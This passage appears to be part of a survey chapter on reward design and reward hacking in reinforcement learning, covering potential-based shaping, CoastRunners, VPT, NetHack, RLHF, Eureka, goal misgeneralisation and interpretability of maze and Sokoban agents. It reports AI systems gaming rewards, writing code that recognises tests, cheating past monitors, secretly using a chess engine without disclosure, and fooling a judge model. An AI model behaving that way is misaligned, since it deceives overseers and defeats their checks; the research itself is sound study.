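Including the previous button in the state fixes this, because the reward can then depend on whether the agent switched. This is often possible, so the result is less damaging than it first appears. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. However, it needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour, which nobody could write down for Minecraft. They also prove that there may be no single reward function that works for a task in several environments, even if each environment has a suitable one.

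The practical difficulty for a designer is usually finding the right numbers. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

A reward can express the goal correctly and still be too rare to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

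Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to every step from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policies with the extra reward are then exactly the best policies without it. To see why, take a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 2 and 5 and a discount factor of 0.9:

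| Step | Extra reward | Value at the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.81 × (−5) = −4.05 |

The last column adds up to 0. Arriving in B adds 0.9 × 2, and leaving B one step later subtracts 2, which is discounted to 0.9 × 2. The same happens in C. If the designer had instead given a reward of 1 for each of the first two steps, a lap would be worth 1.9, and circling forever about 7.

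An agent that starts in B collects a total of −2 in extra rewards whether it circles forever or leaves at once for a final state with a potential of 0. In general, the extra rewards lower the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. In the corridor, even the 0.2 per circuit would have been harmless if stepping right from cell 1 had also earned 2 and stepping back into cell 1 had brought a penalty of 1.8.

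*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds a condition for tasks that end. Designers usually set the potential of every final state to 0, because otherwise an agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. The potential may also change during training, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

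Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward, such as OpenAI Five's, can change the best policy in some environment. According to *AI Finds A Way*, for example, researchers rewarded StarCraft II agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents let their enemies recover and then damaged them again. A matching penalty whenever a shield recovered would have removed most or all of the net reward from this cycle.

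A good potential also speeds up learning. If Φ(s) equals the true value of each state, the best action is the one with the highest immediate shaped reward, so the agent doesn't need to look further ahead. But the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the goal the original reward expresses, even if that goal is wrong.

### CoastRunners: points instead of a finish

In specification gaming, or reward hacking, an agent collects high reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a famous example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers included in an internal set of racing tests.

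The reward was the game's score, which increased when the boat hit targets along the course. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race and had assumed that the score would reflect this. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

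Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the agent was excellent at racing, so the researchers had to watch the boat to notice the problem. The same reward might have worked on a course without a lagoon or with targets that didn't reappear, so a designer can't check a reward function without also checking the environment.

### VPT: crafting rewards without usable items

OpenAI trained VPT, a Minecraft agent, first on YouTube videos and then with rewards for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reward function detected when an item appeared in the player's inventory, but the designers meant the agent to craft the item and use it for the next step.

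The agent learned to use a glitch to collect rewards for items it hadn't made. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory. The player keeps the materials but can't use the item. The agent could get the reward for a crafting table this way, for example, but then had no table on which to make a wooden pickaxe.

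The agent made no progress on later items, which gave the researchers a warning sign that the CoastRunners team lacked. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the model trained on general gameplay videos, it failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe. They suspected the false crafting was the main reason.

The problem didn't occur when training started from a version that had received further training on the first few minutes of human games. That version was already good at gathering materials and crafting basic tools, so it could reach the later rewards, which require real items. An agent with these skills would forgo much larger rewards if it used the glitch to get a small immediate one. Only the less skilled agent got stuck on the glitch, even though both had the same reward function.

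### Pantograph: a picture as the goal

Designers can avoid writing a reward function by showing the agent a picture of the result they want. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a four-billion-parameter model that learns from gameplay videos. In training, a later frame of a video serves as the goal for the earlier part, so every video is an example of reaching some goal. The model learns to estimate roughly how likely the goal frame is to appear in the agent's future. It then learns to act from a smaller set of recordings that include the players' actions.

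People use pictures to ask Pan to extend a wall, add a wooden floor or harvest and replant crops. They want a change in the world, but the model estimates the chance of seeing a certain image. Pantograph reports reward hacking in this system too. The approach leaves room for it because a picture shows the world from only one position. An agent asked for a longer wall could, in principle, stand where the existing wall looks longer.

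### Why almost any proxy has a loophole

Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

Suppose the true reward counts the dust a robot removes from the kitchen and the hall, while the proxy counts only the dust from the kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen is good under both, but a robot that gives up cleaning the hall to remove slightly more dust from the kitchen improves its proxy return and does worse at its real job.

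Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, the only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that treat all policies as equally good. This is because the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Two nontrivial rewards that rank policies differently put different weights on these frequencies, so some shift in the frequencies raises one return while lowering the other.

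This result shows that some change in policy can raise the proxy reward while making the outcome worse, but training may never find that change. Useful proxies that can't be hacked also exist if one considers only a limited set of policies, but better agents can carry out more policies.

### More capable agents find more loopholes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulations, including road traffic and an Atari game. They varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing the size of the network or the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true reward, which measured what the designers wanted.

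In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop cars on a slip road from merging, so traffic on the main road flowed quickly while the waiting cars stood still. In some experiments, true reward rose with capability up to a point and then dropped sharply, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

A 2024 case from NetHack fits this pattern. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character several floors down. Besides the reward for reaching her, the agent received a reward based on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game. It succeeded in 40% of games, while earlier methods had often failed completely.

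The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent stayed on the first floor. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually, a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as success. The flaw had been in the benchmark all along, but earlier agents hadn't explored well enough to find it.

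### Language models that cheat

Language models trained with reinforcement learning also exploit flaws in their reward functions. For instance, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may write code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that developers have reported reward hacking in recent frontier models.

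Designers can have a second program monitor the model's attempts and penalise any cheating it detects, but the monitor then becomes part of the reward. The model can get more reward either by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues propose letting the model learn from detected cheating, but confining that learning to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these weights could also prevent forms of cheating that the monitor hadn't detected. They tested this only on small models with simple monitors.

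Some apparent cheating seems to come partly from instructions with more than one reasonable reading. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra received a chess task that was supposed to measure "your ability", and it secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition saying that the moves had to come from the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of five attempts. This small test used an already trained model, so it doesn't show what training rewarded. The ambiguity also doesn't excuse the model's failure to disclose the chess program.

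### Learning the reward from human comparisons

If people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, a program can try to learn the formula from their judgments. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that this works for deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

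P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person will pick the first clip. If the person picks the second, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the reward model's output as if it were a game score, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which would be hard to describe in a formula, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. On standard robot tasks, training with about 700 comparisons came close to the results of training on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent did worse in several games than one trained by the same algorithm on the score, but it did better in the racing game Enduro because people favoured any progress towards overtaking other cars.

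The method replaces a flawed formula with human judgments, which can also be wrong. In one experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from a single camera angle. The agent learned to hold the hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp although the hand held nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which they could do only because they had noticed the problem.

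The reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting comparisons early and kept training the agent, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. New comparisons would have given the reward model the missing information.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models to score well on the smaller reward models. At first, the large model's scores rose too, but with further optimisation they fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Larger reward models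 and more comparisons reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function as computer code. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the source code of the simulation. Each round works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each one.
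3. A fixed measure of success for the task, such as how often the robot reaches its target, scores the trained agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with statistics about how its parts changed during training, and writes improved versions.

After five rounds, Eureka's rewards produced better agents than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen after first training on simpler movements.

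That is strong evidence that language models can do much of the trial and error in reward design. But people still had to write the measure of success, and Eureka selects the reward functions that score best on it. If that measure has a loophole, testing many reward functions makes it more likely that one will lead an agent to exploit it. *DrEureka* (2024), which applies the method to physical robots, explicitly asks the language model for safe behaviour, since a policy that scores well in simulation may be too violent for a real machine.

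Using a second language model to judge success removes the need for a written measure, but the first model's output can mislead the judge. *AI Finds A Way* describes an example from ACES, a system for generating a varied collection of programming puzzles. One language model writes the puzzles, and another identifies the skills each one requires. In one test, the first model added comments that labeled its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second model repeated those labels without checking the code. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the judge.

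Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it applies to rewards that designers add to a correct task reward. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned or generated reward usually replaces the task reward. Unless someone proves a separate link between the two, the best policy for the replacement may perform poorly on the task reward.

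## Does a trained agent pursue the goal its reward describes?

A designer can get the reward exactly right and still get an agent that does something else in a new situation. The reward function scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained network may also represent a goal, meaning that something inside it stands for an outcome and steers the agent towards it. But training doesn't guarantee that such a goal exists, or that it matches the outcome that earned the reward. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the measure of success that shapes an agent and the states the agent steers towards. After training stops, the measure no longer shapes the agent, but the agent continues to steer towards those states.

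In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues something that only correlated with the reward during training, so it earns a low reward in new situations, unlike in specification gaming, where the agent earns a high reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

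The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But a reward for reaching the end would have been identical in every training level, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. In such cases, Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn whichever goal is easier for its network.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often reach it by chance. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

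When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent found coins anywhere in a level. The 100,000 original levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end.

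Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected negative rewards.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze where a mouse must reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner during testing, wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped only partly, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

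In a second maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't rely on its location. In the test, the agent could go to a red line or a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer meant, because the training reward fits both "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing".

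In the third test, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and keys were useful only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

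### One agent, two apparent goals

In CoinRun, PPO's policy and value function learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 images and found much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere. The presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. So the reward was for the coin, the value function had learned to favour the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. There is no single answer to what the agent was pursuing, even though it had only one reward function.

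### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Someone who already knows about the problem can easily add a few levels with a misplaced coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that finds such levels automatically. Like AdA's curriculum, their method favours levels with high regret, where the agent's return is far below the best possible.

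Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.01 on average, which is too little for ordinary training to reliably correct its behavior. But its regret in those rare levels is 1. If the program picks high-regret levels until they make up half of training, the average loss rises to 0.5.

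Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealised form of training that minimises the agent's worst regret over all possible levels. If training comes within a small margin ε of the minimum, the agent also comes within ε of the best possible return in any new mixture of those levels. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because if the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one make up a share of ε or less, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can be within ε of the best average return.

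Experiments tested practical versions of the method in three small grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training on random levels taught the right goal only when about 10% of the levels were ones where the right goal and the wrong one led to different behavior. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the world with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% of these levels, and some succeeded with fewer.

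The methods still failed when telling levels were very rare, because a program can't replay a level it has never generated. Regret was also hard to estimate, because the program usually treats the best return so far in a level as the best possible one. In a version of keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated its regret there, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the exact best return, the same method worked in all three worlds, even with one telling level in 100,000.

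These results are promising, but they depend on the simulator being able to produce levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned, and on the reward being correct in those levels. Regret-based training won't help if the reward function itself favours the corner.

### Is reward the optimisation target?

The CoinRun agent failed to learn the designers' goal, but it could also have failed by learning to seek the reward itself. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting agents to do this. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

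Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot has never acted on a prediction about the button, the presses have no such computation to strengthen. The robot may later work out that it could change its own future behaviour by pressing the button. But Turner sees no reason why it would do so, since its training has made it put rubbish in bins.

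Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly care about other things. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the best policy for a reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly, and a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

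Turner concludes that designers should treat reward as a tool for strengthening the right computations, and stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise. The CoinRun result fits his account, since the agent ran past the only source of reward. But the result is weak evidence about reward-seeking, because the agent saw only the game screen and could get reward only by playing the game.

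In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The writer Gwern Branwen thinks even this claim is too broad. In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a 2024 discussion, he compares two networks that choose between two slot-machine arms. The first has no memory and learns to choose the left arm, which gives the reward. If the arms are swapped after training, it keeps choosing left. The second has a memory, receives its past rewards as input and trains on arms that sometimes swap. After a few failures it switches arms, even though its weights are fixed. PPO or a similar algorithm can therefore produce a network that itself adjusts its behaviour to get reward.

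This is a good objection to any claim that model-free training can't produce such agents, and the bandit agents of Wang, Duan and their colleagues already behaved this way in 2016. But it doesn't show that the second network would pass Turner's test. On a slot machine the task is to get the reward, so an agent never has to choose between the task and the reward.

Another reply in the discussion cites AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching for a win, the outcome its reward measures. With unlimited search, errors in its value estimates would not affect its play. In practice the estimates matter a great deal. KataGo, for example, lost to adversaries even when it searched very deeply.

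Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument. Their training data includes text about rewards and grading, so they may already produce reasoning such as "what will the grader accept?" before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. *Physics of RL* (2026) reports that such reasoning has appeared in real training, and uses a simple mathematical model to study when it would spread. In the mathematical model, thinking about the grader can help in every task, while a skill specific to one task helps mainly in that task. Training on more varied tasks can therefore favour reward-seeking. The model assumes that thinking about the grader brings an advantage on average, and nobody has tested its predictions in an experiment.

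High reward in training doesn't show whether an agent pursues the goal its reward describes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of AI system that could all score equally well: one that seeks reward, one that seeks reward only as a means to a long-term aim, and one with a patchwork of habits that happen to fit its training tasks. Their behavior would differ only in situations where these motives favor different actions.

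### What the earlier agents act on

DQN comes closest to acting on reward directly, since it picks the action with the highest estimated return. But it does not separately represent which events earn reward. If bricks in Breakout stopped giving points after training, the estimates would stay the same and the agent would keep breaking them. Training also clipped the rewards, so the estimates were never predictions of the actual score.

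Dreamer has a separate reward predictor, but its policy depends on the predictor only during training. Replacing the predictor with one for a different task would therefore not change Dreamer's behavior until the policy had trained again. MuZero uses predicted rewards in its search before each move, so a new reward predictor could change its play immediately, although its value estimates and move probabilities would still reflect the old reward.

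AdA is the clearest case of an agent with an identifiable goal, because it receives the goal as an input. But an agent doesn't necessarily follow the goal it is given. AdA, for example, kept going to the wrong cube.

### Steering a maze-solver from the inside

Researchers can test whether a network represents a goal by changing its internal activity and seeing whether the agent heads somewhere else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment on one of Langosco's maze networks, which was trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five-square region at the top right. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. The researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations, each produced by one filter) that tracked the cheese's position.

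According to the researchers' blog post of the same title, they could draw the mouse to a nearby square they chose by changing a single activation out of tens of thousands. This worked reliably for squares towards the top right and less reliably elsewhere. They scored each edit by how much more likely the mouse became to follow the path to the chosen square, adjusted for path length. The average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

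They also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in its activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector", the mouse ignored the cheese. Turner, who worked on the project, made a similar vector for the top right corner, and adding it drew the mouse there. The two vectors could be combined, with some limits.

At least two things influenced where the mouse went, the cheese and the corner, and researchers could adjust their influence on the network separately. That fits a patchwork of influences better than a single goal. The experiments don't establish what the channels represent. A channel that tracks the cheese may represent a target, or only the cheese's location, with the tendency to go there stored elsewhere in the network. Moving the activation would redirect the mouse in both cases.

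### Plans in a Sokoban network

A goal matters more if the agent can plan how to reach it. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The training was model-free and the network had no built-in search, but it performed as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving.

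In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plans directly in the network's activity. They trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict from this activity which way the agent would next push a box off each square. The probes predicted this far better than the same kind of formula applied to the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plans became more accurate.

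The researchers then edited the agent's plans in 200 specially designed levels where it normally pushed a box along a short route. They changed the network's activity to mark a longer route. When they did this at the network's last layer, the agent took the longer route in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% after random changes of the same size. A similar edit to the agent's own walking route worked in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans.

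Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in a network of this type. They found filters that extend a planned path one square at a time, and negative signals from obstacles that erase the last few steps so another path can form.

These findings matter to the dispute over reward because they show that model-free training can produce an agent that plans. But the agent plans how to put boxes on targets, and nobody has found a plan for getting reward itself. The experiments also don't rule out that the agent learned a slightly wrong goal, since putting boxes on targets always earned reward in training. The result may also depend on the network's design, which gives each square of the board its own place in the network and so makes plans easier to form and find. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but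 they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to measure it. Langosco and colleagues used a method that compares two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was heading for some square, and the other is that it followed a fixed rule that chose each move based on what was directly ahead. For paths that led reliably to the wrong square, the method gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, it gave 7%. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules rather than taking them from a trained network, so the test checked only the definition.

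MacDermott, Fox and colleagues developed a more general measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It asks how well one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions, one can write it as

MEG = max_β E[ log p_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here p_β(a | s) is the probability that an otherwise random agent that favours the goal with strength β takes action a in state s, and E is the average over the real agent's behaviour. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the real agent's actions.

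In a much simplified CoinRun with one decision, left or right, an agent that always goes right scores log 2, or 0.69, for the goal "reach the right-hand end". If the coin is always on the right, the agent also scores 0.69 for the goal "reach the coin". If the coin is on the left in half the levels, the agent still scores 0.69 for reaching the end but 0 for reaching the coin, because knowing the coin's position no longer helps to predict what the agent does. An agent that goes right only 90% of the time scores 0.37 for reaching the end.

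The example also shows that the measure can't distinguish two goals unless the test includes situations where they lead to different actions. Someone also has to propose the goals to test. If any goal were allowed, every agent would count as perfectly goal-directed, because its goal could be defined as taking exactly the actions it took. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals in terms of outcomes, such as the states an agent reaches, rather than actions.

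They tested the measure only in small experiments, and it describes behaviour without showing what happens inside a network. They hope to extend it to goals defined over a network's internal activity, which would connect it to work like the maze experiments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) casts doubt on both approaches, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.
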